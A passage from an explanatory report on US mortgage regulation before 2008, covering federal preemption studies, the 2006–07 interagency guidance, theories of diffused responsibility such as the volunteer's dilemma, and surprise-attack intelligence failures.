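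Fixed-rate refinancings illustrate their method. Before preemption, the odds of serious delinquency on national banks' loans in states with strong laws were 0.653 times the odds on their loans in other states. For loans from 2005 and 2006, the figure was 0.786, or 20% higher. Because defaults might have risen in the strong-law states for reasons unrelated to preemption, the researchers also looked at independent lenders, which still had to obey state law. The independents' figure, measured against the same baseline, barely changed, from 1.001 to 1.003. Dividing the banks' change by the independents' change gives a "preemption effect" of 1.20. A figure above 1 means that national banks' loans got worse relative to the independents' loans after the rule.

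| Kind of loan | Loans in the sample | Effect on 2004 loans | Effect on 2005–06 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rate refinancing | 185,793 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Adjustable-rate refinancing | 333,320 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Fixed-rate purchase | 139,128 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| Adjustable-rate purchase | 409,230 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The 20% effect appears in only one of the four groups, which contains about a sixth of the loans. Ding and colleagues explained that state laws were generally stricter about refinancing, so national banks had less to gain from an exemption on purchase loans. That could explain a figure near 1, but not the 0.69 for adjustable-rate purchase loans, which, read the same way, would mean that preemption made those loans much safer. The independents' loans were probably a poor comparison for that group, because they got far worse after 2003 and the method treats all of that deterioration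 as a change in market conditions.

The researchers also gave no margin of error for the combined figures, and their sample of 2002–03 loans left out any that had been paid off or foreclosed on by December 2006. The published version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012), again found that default risk rose more among exempt loans, but the result was most robust for adjustable-rate refinancings, where the 2010 report had found almost no effect. Both versions support the direction of the finding, but the 20% figure is weak evidence of its size.

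The evidence on loan terms is stronger. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) compared loans by national banks with loans by other lenders in the same county and month, so a local surge in demand would affect both groups. By its most conservative estimate, national banks were about 14% more likely than other lenders to include a penalty for early repayment after the rule. About 30% of all loans in the sample had one. National banks' borrowers also had credit scores about 40 points lower on average than before. The result on penalties held when the researchers added a comparison with states without predatory lending laws, and when they matched each national bank loan to a similar loan from another lender.

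They also found that in counties where national banks had a large share of the market, competing lenders became 7% more likely to make adjustable-rate loans, and 4% to 5% more likely to make loans that let borrowers put off repaying the principal. State laws did not directly restrict these features. They found no such change in counties where national banks had a small share. Competitors' loans were also 3.5% more likely to default in the counties where national banks had a large share. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), keeps the findings on penalties and competitors, and adds that the competitors attracted borrowers with low introductory rates.

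In the earlier study, Ding and colleagues assumed that preemption did not affect independent lenders. If competition from exempt banks pushed independents into riskier loans, dividing by the independents' change removes part of the harm from preemption, and the true effect was larger than their figures suggest.

Neither study shows that preemption caused the crisis. Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that the direct effect on national banks could explain about 10% of the increase in prepayment penalties and similar terms. The rule also took effect just as subprime lending was growing fastest. Some national banks bought independent lenders, so part of the apparent decline in banks' standards may reflect riskier lenders coming under the OCC. Ding and colleagues left out thrifts, which suffered some of the largest failures, because the OTS had exempted them so early.

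### How lenders chose their regulator

The OCC and the OTS got almost all their funding from fees paid by the firms they supervised. A firm could change regulators by changing its charter, and its fees then went to the new regulator. McCoy argued that both agencies therefore had a motive to exempt their firms from state lending laws. The number of thrifts was falling, and the exemption gave the remaining ones a reason to keep their charters. The OCC knew that a national bank could become a thrift to get the exemption.

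JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the OCC's rule, as Ding and colleagues noted. In March 2007 Countrywide, the country's largest mortgage lender, converted its national bank into a thrift, which changed its regulator from the OCC to the OTS. The OTS had reportedly promised to be "less antagonistic". Six months after the conversion, the OTS promoted the deputy director of the region where Countrywide had its headquarters, which some observers saw as a reward.

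It is harder to show that fear of losing firms stopped a regulator from acting. The fees and charter changes establish a motive, but an official who sincerely believed in light regulation would have made many of the same decisions. There is also some evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Di Maggio and colleagues cite research finding that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors, so a bank that wanted lenient supervision might have preferred a state charter. But those ratings concern a bank's soundness, and a bank can be sound while its customers take out loans they can't repay.

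The OTS had the worst record. Thrifts it supervised accounted for five of the seven biggest bank and thrift failures in 2007 and 2008. It kept examiners permanently at Washington Mutual, the largest thrift. Yet in each year from 2004 to 2006, more than half of Washington Mutual's real estate loans were subprime loans, second mortgages or adjustable-rate loans with optional low payments. Thrifts specialised in home loans, so a fall in house prices would have hurt them under any regulator. But the OTS issued no binding rule against these loans, and it had already told the states they could not apply their own rules.

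## The joint mortgage guidance of 2006 and 2007

The OTS and the OCC had displaced most state lending laws for the lenders they supervised, so restraining new kinds of mortgage at those lenders fell mainly to federal regulators. Five of them (the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OTS and the NCUA) chose to use joint guidance, a supervisory statement that several agencies agree on and issue together. They issued guidance in September 2006 on loans that let borrowers put off repaying the principal, and in June 2007, after New Century had filed for bankruptcy, on subprime loans with low initial rates.

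### From the first concerns to the final texts

It is unclear when examiners first became worried. The agencies had issued guidance on subprime lending in 1999 and 2001. In May 2005 they issued guidance on home equity lines of credit, which let owners borrow against their houses as needed. The home equity guidance recommended that borrowers with interest-only or variable-rate lines show that they could pay off the whole line over its term. The agencies were therefore already using the central idea of the later guidance seven months before they proposed it for ordinary mortgages. Their December 2005 draft, *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Products* (2005), cited "regulatory experience" with the riskier loans but gave no date for it.

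| Step | Loans that postpone principal | Subprime loans with low opening rates |
|---|---|---|
| Draft appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal | 29 December 2005 | 8 March 2007 |
| Comment period ends | Late March 2006 | Early May 2007 |
| Letters received | About 100 | 137 |
| Agencies issue the final text | 29 September 2006 | 29 June 2007 |
| Time from draft to final text | Nine months | Just under four months |

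The agencies gave the public until 27 February 2006 to comment on the first draft. They added thirty days after receiving nine written requests for more time.

### Judging a loan by its later payments

The first text dealt mainly with two products. With an interest-only mortgage, the borrower repays no principal for the first few years. With a payment-option mortgage, the borrower chooses how much to pay each month. The smallest payment allowed may not cover the interest, and the lender then adds the shortfall to the debt. Monthly payments on both products rise when the borrower has to start repaying principal.

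Lenders often approved borrowers based on whether they could afford the low early payments. In *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that lenders gave little thought to what would happen when the rates on subprime loans reset. The agencies wanted lenders to check that borrowers could repay at the "fully indexed rate", a published market rate plus the lender's margin, with payments large enough to clear the debt by the end of the loan.

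In an example from the agencies' *Statement on Subprime Mortgage Lending* (2007), someone who earns $42,000 a year borrows $200,000 at a rate fixed at 7% for two years. After that, the rate is the sum of a market rate, which was 5.5% when the statement was issued, and a margin of 6 percentage points, for a total of 11.5%.

| | Opening rate (7%) | Full rate (11.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and interest each month | $1,331 | $1,956 |
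| With $200 for taxes and insurance | $1,531 | $2,156 |
| Share of income before tax | 44% | 62% |

The payment rises by $625 a month even if the market rate stays the same, because the increase is built into the loan on the day the borrower signs. The $1,956 payment is based on what the borrower still owes after two years. A lender following the guidance would have calculated the payment on the original $200,000 over thirty years at 11.5%, which is slightly higher, about $1,981.

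The test would have greatly reduced what people could borrow. To keep the total payment at $1,531, the lender in this example could lend only about $134,000 at the full rate, a third less. The agencies acknowledged in their *Proposed Statement on Subprime Mortgage Lending* (2007) that fewer borrowers would probably qualify and that they might not find another loan of the same size.

For payment-option loans, lenders also had to count the debt that would build up if the borrower made only the minimum payments. If a $200,000 loan could grow by 9%, the lender would test whether the borrower could repay $218,000.

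In both texts, the agencies discouraged lenders from accepting a borrower's word about income unless other facts clearly reduced the need to check it. In 2007 they added that charging a higher interest rate did not justify skipping the check. They also told lenders to include property tax and insurance when judging whether a subprime borrower could pay, and to let borrowers refinance without penalty for a reasonable time before the rate reset, typically at least 60 days.

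### Why the 2006 text left out the usual subprime loan

The loan in the example is a "2/28", with a fixed rate for two years and a variable one for the remaining 28. The Commission called loans of this type the workhorses of the market for subprime securities. But the agencies' *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Product Risks* (2006) covered only loans that let the borrower postpone principal or interest. The usual 2/28 borrower repays some principal from the first month, and a footnote in the final text excluded all such "fully amortizing" loans.

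Some two-year loans fell within the definition. Brown, Li and colleagues (2006), who worked for legal and housing groups in California, described a mechanic and his wife with take-home pay of less than $2,400 a month. A broker had arranged a $531,000 loan for them at 5% for two years, after which the rate would be at least 10.25%. This was the kind of loan the agencies were about to cover, because it was also interest-only. The guidance would not have covered the same rate increase if the couple had also been repaying principal.

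The agencies knew that other adjustable-rate loans carried many of the same risks, but said they were more concerned about loans on which the borrower was not reducing the debt, or was adding to it. This ranking is sensible if the main worry is how much the borrower will owe, but it works badly for the size of the monthly payment, which in the example rises by almost half even though the borrower has repaid principal throughout.

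In 2007 the agencies conceded that the earlier guidance "may not explicitly pertain" to these subprime loans, though they thought lenders should still have considered its principles. A cautious lender might have done so, but one that wanted to keep making 2/28 loans could cite the footnote as a reason not to.

### What lenders objected to

Most of the banks and industry groups that commented on the first draft found it too prescriptive. They argued that lenders had offered these products successfully for years, and that the guidance would stifle innovation and shut out qualified borrowers. They also thought it unrealistic to test whether borrowers could afford payments they would probably never make, since most sell or refinance long before a mortgage ends.

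The argument from experience had some merit. Herbert Sandler of Golden West, a California thrift, told the Commission that for 25 years its payment-option loans had performed exactly as its simulations predicted. But Countrywide and Washington Mutual later sold versions on which the full payment could start after as little as five years, and Golden West's own loans went bad in large numbers once house prices fell. The agencies were right to describe many of these loans as "untested in a stressed environment".

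The agencies also had a good answer to the point about refinancing. Lenders could not assume that borrowers would always be able to pay off their loans early, because how long people keep a mortgage depends on house prices and interest rates. The agencies kept the full-rate test in the final text.

Many lenders complained that competitors not covered by the guidance would take their business. John Stumpf, the head of Wells Fargo, gave this complaint some support when he told the Commission about his bank's decision not to make payment-option loans. "We did lose revenue, and we did lose volume," he said. The decision also shows that a large bank could turn the business down without waiting for its regulator.

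A smaller group of commenters, including several community bankers, wanted the agencies to go further. Some of them warned that the loans were feeding speculation and would cause severe problems in a downturn. Their comments were a warning about the housing market, addressed to all five agencies at once.

Lenders and consumer groups had a similar argument in 2007. The Mortgage Bankers Association feared strict guidance would take away "critical financing options", according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Agencies Issue Proposed Statement on Subprime Mortgage Lending*. Lenders added that borrowers already in these loans might not be able to refinance out of them. Consumer groups answered that moving someone into another unaffordable loan was no solution. The Center for Responsible Lending supported the full-rate test and urged the agencies not to weaken it.

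### Whether the agencies disagreed

The notices give only the agencies' joint position, so it is much harder to establish what they disagreed about among themselves. The wording did become milder between the first draft and the final text. In December 2005 the agencies wrote that these loans "often are inappropriate" for people with large debts, little equity and low credit scores. In the matching passage of September 2006, they only told lenders to recognise the effect of higher payments on such borrowers. In the draft they also advised against letting people with minimal equity postpone their payments, and in the final text they added an exception for loans with other significant safeguards.

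The agencies attributed their changes to commenters' concerns and the need for clarity. One of the agencies may have pushed for softer language, but there is no way to tell from the two texts whether any did, or which one. In 2007, however, the wording on penalties for early repayment became firmer. The agencies had first "strongly" encouraged lenders to end these penalties by the time the rate reset, and in the final text they said that the penalties should not last past the reset.

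When the Commission wrote that "the regulators were not on the same page", it was introducing the dispute over preemption, in which the OCC and the OTS opposed the states. That was a serious disagreement about mortgage lending, but it is not evidence that the five agencies fought over the guidance.

### The limits of guidance

The agencies wrote "should" where a binding rule would have used "must", and they said they had not prohibited any of the practices they discussed. When Scott Albinson (2006) of the OTS sent the *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Product Risks* to the chief executives of thrifts, he called its contents "sound practices".

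Guidance still had some influence on supervised banks. Examiners could ask a bank that managed these loans badly to take remedial action. If a bank lent to people who could repay only by selling or refinancing the house, its regulator could criticise it or make it hold more capital. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Long-Awaited Guidance on Nontraditional Loans Stresses Repayment Ability, Clearer Disclosures* (2006) reported that some lenders were grumbling but that it was unclear whether the market would change much.

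Both texts applied to banks, thrifts and credit unions, and to the parents and subsidiaries of banks and thrifts. They did not apply to independent lenders such as New Century. John Dugan, who headed the OCC, said that lenders subject only to state law had made well over half of all nonprime loans, which include Alt-A as well as subprime. He was defending preemption at the time, so he had a reason to stress the states' share, but the gap in coverage would have been large even if the true share were much lower.

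To fill that gap, two associations of state regulators announced in June 2006 that they would adapt the federal text and offer it to the states to apply to the lenders and brokers they licensed. In March 2007 they promised a parallel version of the subprime statement. Each state had to decide whether to adopt the text, so covering the whole market would have required action by dozens more regulators.

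Senator Christopher Dodd found the 2007 statement laudable but thought regulators should write rules that protected consumers more strongly, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Interagency Guidance on Subprime Lending Elicits Predictable Responses, Mixed Review from Dodd* (2007). The Fed could have written such a rule on its own and applied it to every lender.

### What the delay cost

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on the lending that the first delay could have affected. Brown and colleagues cited a trade paper's figure that about a third of the $924 billion in home loans made in the third quarter of 2005 were interest-only or payment-option loans. At that pace, roughly $103 billion a month, lenders would have made about $920 billion of these loans in the nine months between the draft and the final text.

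The real cost was certainly much smaller than the $920 billion lent, because most of a loan's value isn't lost even when the borrower defaults. Many borrowers would have passed the full-rate test, and some commenters claimed that lenders already applied it to payment-option loans. Independent lenders could have ignored the guidance, and banks might have followed it only loosely. The calculation also assumes that the agencies could have issued the final version on the day they published the draft, without waiting for comments. If they had taken just under four months, as they did in 2007, the final version would have come about five months earlier, a period that accounts for a little over $500 billion of the lending.

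For subprime loans, the same method gives at most $200 billion for the four months spent on the second text, since lenders made about $600 billion of these loans in 2006, or $50 billion a month. This is even more of an overestimate, because some subprime loans had fixed rates and the market was collapsing by the spring of 2007. But by leaving the usual 2/28 loan out of the 2006 text, the agencies delayed guidance on it by another nine months, or up to $450 billion of lending on the same assumptions. Their choice of which loans to cover probably left more lending without guidance than the time they took over the second text.

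### Whether the need for agreement caused the delay

The comment period and its extension took up three of the nine months in 2006. The agencies spent the other six reading roughly 100 letters and settling the final text. In 2007 the same five agencies received more letters and finished within eight weeks after comments closed, so the need for five approvals does not by itself explain the nine months.

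The comparison is a little unfair, though, because by 2007 the agencies could reuse the full-rate test they had already agreed on, and the failure of subprime lenders gave them a reason to hurry. Agreeing on the test for the first time may well have added weeks or months in 2006. But a single agency is not always quick either. The Fed needed nobody's consent for its mortgage rule of December 2001, yet adopted it the year after the hearings that led to it.

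Each agency could also have issued guidance on its own to the institutions it supervised, as the OCC had done in 2002 with an advisory letter on unfair or deceptive practices. An agency that acted alone would have heard more complaints about unfair competition, and some of its banks might have switched to another regulator. Joint guidance avoided these problems among banks and thrifts, but it gave every agency a say over the wording and the date. The drafts set a deadline for public comments but not for issuing the final guidance.

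## How responsibility spread over many people can stop anyone from acting

Each of the five federal agencies behind the mortgage guidance of 2006 could have issued guidance to its own institutions, but they waited until they had agreed on one text. People often blame this kind of delay on having too many bodies responsible. They may mean that investigators can't easily say afterwards who was at fault, or that each body did less beforehand because another might act.

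When many people share responsibility, difficulty assigning blame and failure to act can each occur without the other. Suppose twenty engineers each make a small mistake in designing a bridge, and the bridge falls. Blame is difficult to divide, even though all of them worked hard. Now suppose three flatmates smell gas, and nobody rings the gas company because each assumes another has. All three are clearly at fault.

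### Blame when many people contributed

The difficulty of assigning blame is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected two common solutions. One is to blame whoever is at the top, but leaders who say they take full responsibility seldom suffer for it, and saying so often ends the search for who did what. The other is to blame only the organisation, which makes every member equally guilty or equally excused.

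Thompson preferred to judge individuals. He considered an official responsible for an outcome if her actions or omissions helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials can excuse themselves by denying any of these conditions, but Thompson argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that most of these excuses are weaker than they sound.

Officials in a large organisation can often say truthfully that someone else would have done what they did, because people there are easily replaced. But if that excuse clears one official, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If two agencies must both approve a rule and both refuse, each can truthfully say that the rule would have failed anyway. Thompson's test counts both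 refusals as causes, because either would have blocked the rule alone if the other agency had agreed. The excuse is even weaker when several bodies could each have prevented a harm alone. The harm would not have happened if any one of them had acted, so each body's inaction was a cause even on the strictest test.

Ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. She can be at fault for an error she didn't foresee if she should have known that errors of that kind were likely, for instance because a drilling crew was under pressure to finish quickly. By this standard, a bank regulator in 2005 who didn't foresee the failure of Lehman Brothers could still be at fault if she should have expected many borrowers to default once their payments rose.

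An official who claims she had no choice usually means she disliked her options. In Aristotle's example, a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship still makes a choice. Thompson applied this point to the regulators of offshore drilling. They may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety.

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote in 1998 that as more people share responsibility for an act, each person's share shrinks in proportion (quoted in Nollkaemper 2015, *Diffusion of Responsibility*). This is a doubtful rule for assigning blame, because if each of five organizations could have prevented a disaster alone, it is odd to treat each as only a fifth as guilty as it would have been if it were the only one. But the rule may well describe how much blame officials expect to receive, which could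 affect what they do.

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied whether better procedures could avoid the problem. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), they thought Thompson had been too quick to call the difficulty one of principle. They later proved, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, that some of it is unavoidable. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if she helped cause it and had another option that would have made her less likely to help cause it.

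A void is a feature of an outcome that nobody is responsible for. In one example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and they go to different places. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Only Alice and Ben are theorists, and only Ben and Charlie are men. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a theorist but not for hiring a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie, and the chair is responsible for both.

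Braham and van Hees proved that a procedure can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one person can force any outcome she likes. A group that shares power, and wants somebody to be responsible for everything it does, must therefore accept some fragmentation. Braham and van Hees thought this an acceptable trade-off. The theorem shows only that a void or fragmentation will arise in some possible run of the procedure, which may be a rare one. It does not address whether the members of a group hold back from acting.

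Thompson accepted that the search for culprits has a limit, because a financial crisis does far more harm than the people who made mistakes could fairly be held responsible for. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson proposed that governments also appoint overseers to monitor how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes. Investigators would then know whom to question if the organisation failed again.

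One of Thompson's examples was the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Several agencies shared oversight of drilling, none had overall authority, and the main one had to promote the industry as well as regulate it. He favoured splitting those two tasks and adding a citizens' council to challenge the experts. For the financial crisis, he looked at the rating agencies, which judged the safety of mortgage securities and took their fees from the banks selling them. The Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security, so that banks could not shop around for a good rating, but Congress left the board out of the final Dodd-Frank Act.

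Thompson admitted the irony of treating a problem of many hands by adding more hands. He thought it could work if each new body had a precise job and no conflicting interests. An overseer still differs from the owner of a warning, because she monitors how tasks are divided, and somebody else may have to deal with the danger.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game that shows why people might do less when others could act. Suppose n bodies receive the same warning, and any one of them can prevent the harm alone. Each gains b if at least one acts, but a body that acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each decides without knowing what the others will do.

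A body that acts gets b − c for certain, while one that waits gets b unless all the others wait too. If each body waits with probability q, the chance that the other n − 1 all wait is q^(n−1), so waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

In equilibrium, acting and waiting must be worth the same. If acting were worth more, every body would act, and each would then do better by waiting. If waiting were worth more, every body would wait, and each would then do better by acting. Setting the two values equal gives:

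q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

Nobody acts if all n bodies wait. The probability of that is q^n, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a quarter of what each body gains, the results are as follows.

| Number of bodies | Chance that a given body acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1% | 25% |

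As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises toward 25%, and most of the increase comes with the first few bodies. The bodies gain nothing from one another's presence, since each gets b − c on average, exactly what it would get by acting every time.

*Let George Do It*, a later paper on the game, notes that this is the only equilibrium in which all the bodies behave alike. In other equilibria, one particular body acts and the rest wait. None of them would gain by changing course, since the body that acts would lose b by stopping and the others would incur c for nothing by acting too. The bodies only need to know which of them is to act, so naming an owner could solve the problem without new powers or threats of punishment.

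Naming one body to act would solve the problem only if that body's own gain from acting, b, exceeds its own cost, c. The public may gain enormously, but b includes only what the body itself stands to gain or avoid losing. If c is greater than b, the body does nothing, whether it is alone or one of many such bodies. Only the Fed could have written a mortgage rule for every lender, so it had no other body to wait for. Its inaction needs another explanation, such as a high cost of acting or doubt about the danger.

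Doubt about a warning also makes members of a group more likely to wait. Suppose a body loses 1 unit by acting, and preventing the harm is worth 4 units to each body. If the warning has only an even chance of being right, the expected gain falls from 4 to 2, and the chance that none of five bodies acts rises from 18% to 42%. A body with sole responsibility would still act, unless the chance that the warning is right fell below 25%.

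The game also assumes that each body loses the same amount from inaction however many bodies there are. If officials mainly fear blame, and each body's share shrinks as bodies are added, as Bovens described, the predicted chance that nobody acts is much higher. Suppose a disaster brings 4 units of blame, shared equally, and the burden of acting equals 1 unit. A single body would act, but with two bodies, each risks 2 units of blame and nobody acts 25% of the time. With three, nobody acts 65% of the time. With four, each risks only 1 unit, the same as the burden of acting, so none has a reason to act.

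### What people did in experiments

Laboratory results support only part of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the game with groups of various sizes. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often than smaller ones, while the theory predicts that they would do so more often. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random, which has a large effect in big groups. If each of 100 people had a 5% chance of volunteering for whatever reason, the group would lack a volunteer less than 1% of the time.

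The best-known experiment on the subject, reported in Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), came before the game. New York University students sat in separate rooms and discussed personal problems over an intercom that carried one voice at a time. One participant, actually a recording, said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. Each student believed either that she alone could hear him or that one or four others could too. The experimenters timed how long she took to leave her room and tell an assistant in the corridor.

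| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported it before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All the students who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, while 62% of those who thought four others were listening did so within the six minutes allowed.

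The victim's chance of getting help was about the same whatever the group's size, because a larger group has more people who might report the emergency. Darley and Latané gave the chance that at least one of n listeners reports it as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the probability that each does so independently. With the percentages in the table, this formula gives 85% for one listener, 86% for two and 84% for five. Larger groups would have been slower to get help, however. Within 45 seconds, a single listener would have got help about half the time, and a group of five would not have got help at all.

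A delay of a minute or two can be fatal in a medical emergency. We can't tell from the experiment how long the comparable delay would be for a slow danger such as a build-up of bad loans. It could be harmless, or it could last years. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because two of the three groups had only 13 students each.

Many of the students who did nothing were concerned enough that their hands trembled and they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané's impression was that these students were still torn over whether to help when the experiment ended. They had not completed the fourth step in the path from a warning to an action. The students also said that the presence of others had made no difference to them, although the results suggest that it had. An official could likewise sincerely but wrongly deny that she had left a problem to another agency.

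### From bystanders to agencies

Nollkaemper, a legal scholar, suggests that the bystander effect may also apply to states. He cites the 1968 experiment and Peter Fischer and colleagues' 2011 meta-analysis of bystander research. But that research is about individuals facing an emergency, so applying it to governments is an analogy.

Darley and Latané's students had minutes to respond and could not talk to one another, whereas officials usually have months and can ask other agencies what they are doing. Darley and Latané thought that communication might counteract the bystander effect, but it can also make it worse. If people stay calm while checking whether others are worried, each may conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, describes it as aggravating the bystander effect. Regular meetings between regulators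 could therefore spread either alarm or false calm.

A more serious difference is that the students only had to report the seizure. Darley and Latané distinguished reporting an emergency, which anybody can do, from intervening directly, such as by putting out a fire, which often takes skill or strength. Before 2008, consumer groups and some community bankers gave warnings. The problem arose later, among bodies that had some power to act, and the experiment did not test how such bodies behave.

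The students were also interchangeable, whereas the law gives agencies different jobs. The Fed was reluctant to take over the Federal Trade Commission's job of checking nonbank lenders. This resembles a bystander leaving the matter to someone else, but an official may hold back because she fears exceeding her authority, even if she doubts that the other agency will act.

### Why extra guards may not add much safety

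Governments often respond to a danger by adding more people to watch for it. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Sagan's reasons, as Ghaffarzadegan describes them, are that every new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, the added protection may encourage people to take more risks, and each guard may relax, believing the others will do the job.

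Adding a second guard can make detection worse if both guards relax. Suppose a single guard spots 90% of intruders. Two guards who work independently and just as hard would spot 99%. If each relaxes and spots only 70%, together they spot 91%, barely more than one attentive guard. If each spots only 65%, together they spot 88%, which is less than one attentive guard would spot alone.

Only evidence from real guards can show whether they relax that much, and Sagan's critics doubted that the danger was as general as he implied. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of Sagan's ideas, relaxed guards wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging, but the fall in security as the force grew was caused by infiltration. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper, shows that free-riding alone can make a system with more backups less reliable. Both results depend on the modellers'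 assumptions. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect one another's performance, and thought the issue arose wherever people do safety-critical work.

Another critic, Apostolakis, questioned whether extra guards count as backups, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job. American bank regulators often were not backups for one another. When the OCC missed a problem at a national bank, for example, the FDIC's examiners were usually busy at other banks. Counting the agencies in a field therefore overstates how many could have dealt with a given warning, and so how much each could have relied on the others.

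### Signs to look for in a real case

The theory of diffused responsibility applies when several bodies could each have acted alone and knew that others could too. Inaction of this kind should leave different evidence from inaction caused by one body's refusal or a failure to agree.

| | Each left it to the others | One body chose not to act | The bodies could not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the power | Several bodies, each able to act alone | One body able to act alone | No body able to act without the others |
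| What investigators should find | Officials who assumed that somebody else was dealing with it, and no clear decision | A proposal and reasons for turning it down | Competing drafts or unresolved objections |
| Effect of naming one body to act | It acts, if its gain exceeds its cost | None, unless inaction now carries a penalty | None, unless it can now act without consent |

The volunteer's dilemma does not describe decisions that everybody must agree to. Suppose five bodies must all approve a measure, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so by a certain date. The chance that all five approve in time is only 59%, even though none of them is relying on another to do its work.

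Documents may not show whether officials held back because others could act, partly because the officials may not know this influenced them. A better test is to see what officials do when the number of bodies able to act changes. If they had been leaving a problem to others, they should do more once those others lose the power to act, provided that the problem stays about as dangerous and acting has about the same downsides. They should also respond faster to warnings that only they receive than to similar warnings sent to several agencies.

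The 2004 preemption rules come close to such a change, because they left the OCC with most of the power over national banks' mortgage lending. But the OCC issued its own ban on unaffordable mortgages that year, so it is hard to tell whether the states' absence was the reason. The OCC was not waiting for anyone else to act when it rejected the 2006 protests about JPMorgan Chase's loans.

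## Warnings and responses in intelligence, from Pearl Harbor to 9/11

Surprise attacks are another way to test whether divided responsibility stops governments from acting on warnings. Governments usually investigate these attacks and release secret files, so researchers can often see who received a warning and what they did with it. Since the 1960s, researchers have proposed several explanations for why attacks surprise governments that had been warned. Most would apply even if only one body were responsible.

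### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of September 2001, noted that American officials had expected Japan to strike somewhere but thought the most likely targets were in Southeast Asia. A joint congressional committee blamed errors by the commanders in Hawaii and faults in the military's organisation, according to *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a 2013 book by Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer.

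In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) gave a different explanation for why the United States was so unprepared even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes. She called evidence of the coming attack, such as decoded cables and ship movements, "signals", and the mass of irrelevant, conflicting or mistaken information around it "noise". The Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* quotes her conclusion that there was "as much noise as there were significant sounds". Competent officers could therefore have all the important reports and still not recognize them. Wohlstetter did not expect better technology to solve this. She thought the attacker's advantage had grown since 1941, despite much higher spending on intelligence.

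Analysts might have learned more from the evidence, however. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) reanalyzed the Pearl Harbor signals with a model that updates the probability of each possible attack as evidence arrives. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. The probability of any particular attack was still fairly low, but the potential losses were so large that commanders could have found the estimate useful. Unlike the analysts of 1941, the researchers already knew which radio silence would matter.

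Noise would be a problem even for one analyst working for one commander, but in Hawaii responsibility was also divided. The Army had to protect the fleet in harbour, while the Navy was responsible for long-range air patrols. After Washington warned both commanders in late November that war was near, the Army commander guarded mainly against sabotage and believed the Navy was patrolling, while the Navy commander believed the Army was on full alert. Each relied on precautions the other had not taken, and either could have found this out by asking. A single commander would have had nobody to rely on but himself, though he might still have done little, since neither man expected an attack on Hawaii.

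### Why leaders reject warnings

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He studied surprise attacks from the Second World War to the Yom Kippur War of 1973, in which Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. According to the summary of his findings in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, somebody had raised the alarm in most cases, but leaders either rejected it because of a shared assumption or had become less responsive after earlier false alarms.

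Both happened in Israel. Its military intelligence chiefs believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israeli airfields. Israel had also mobilised troops that spring for an attack that did not come.

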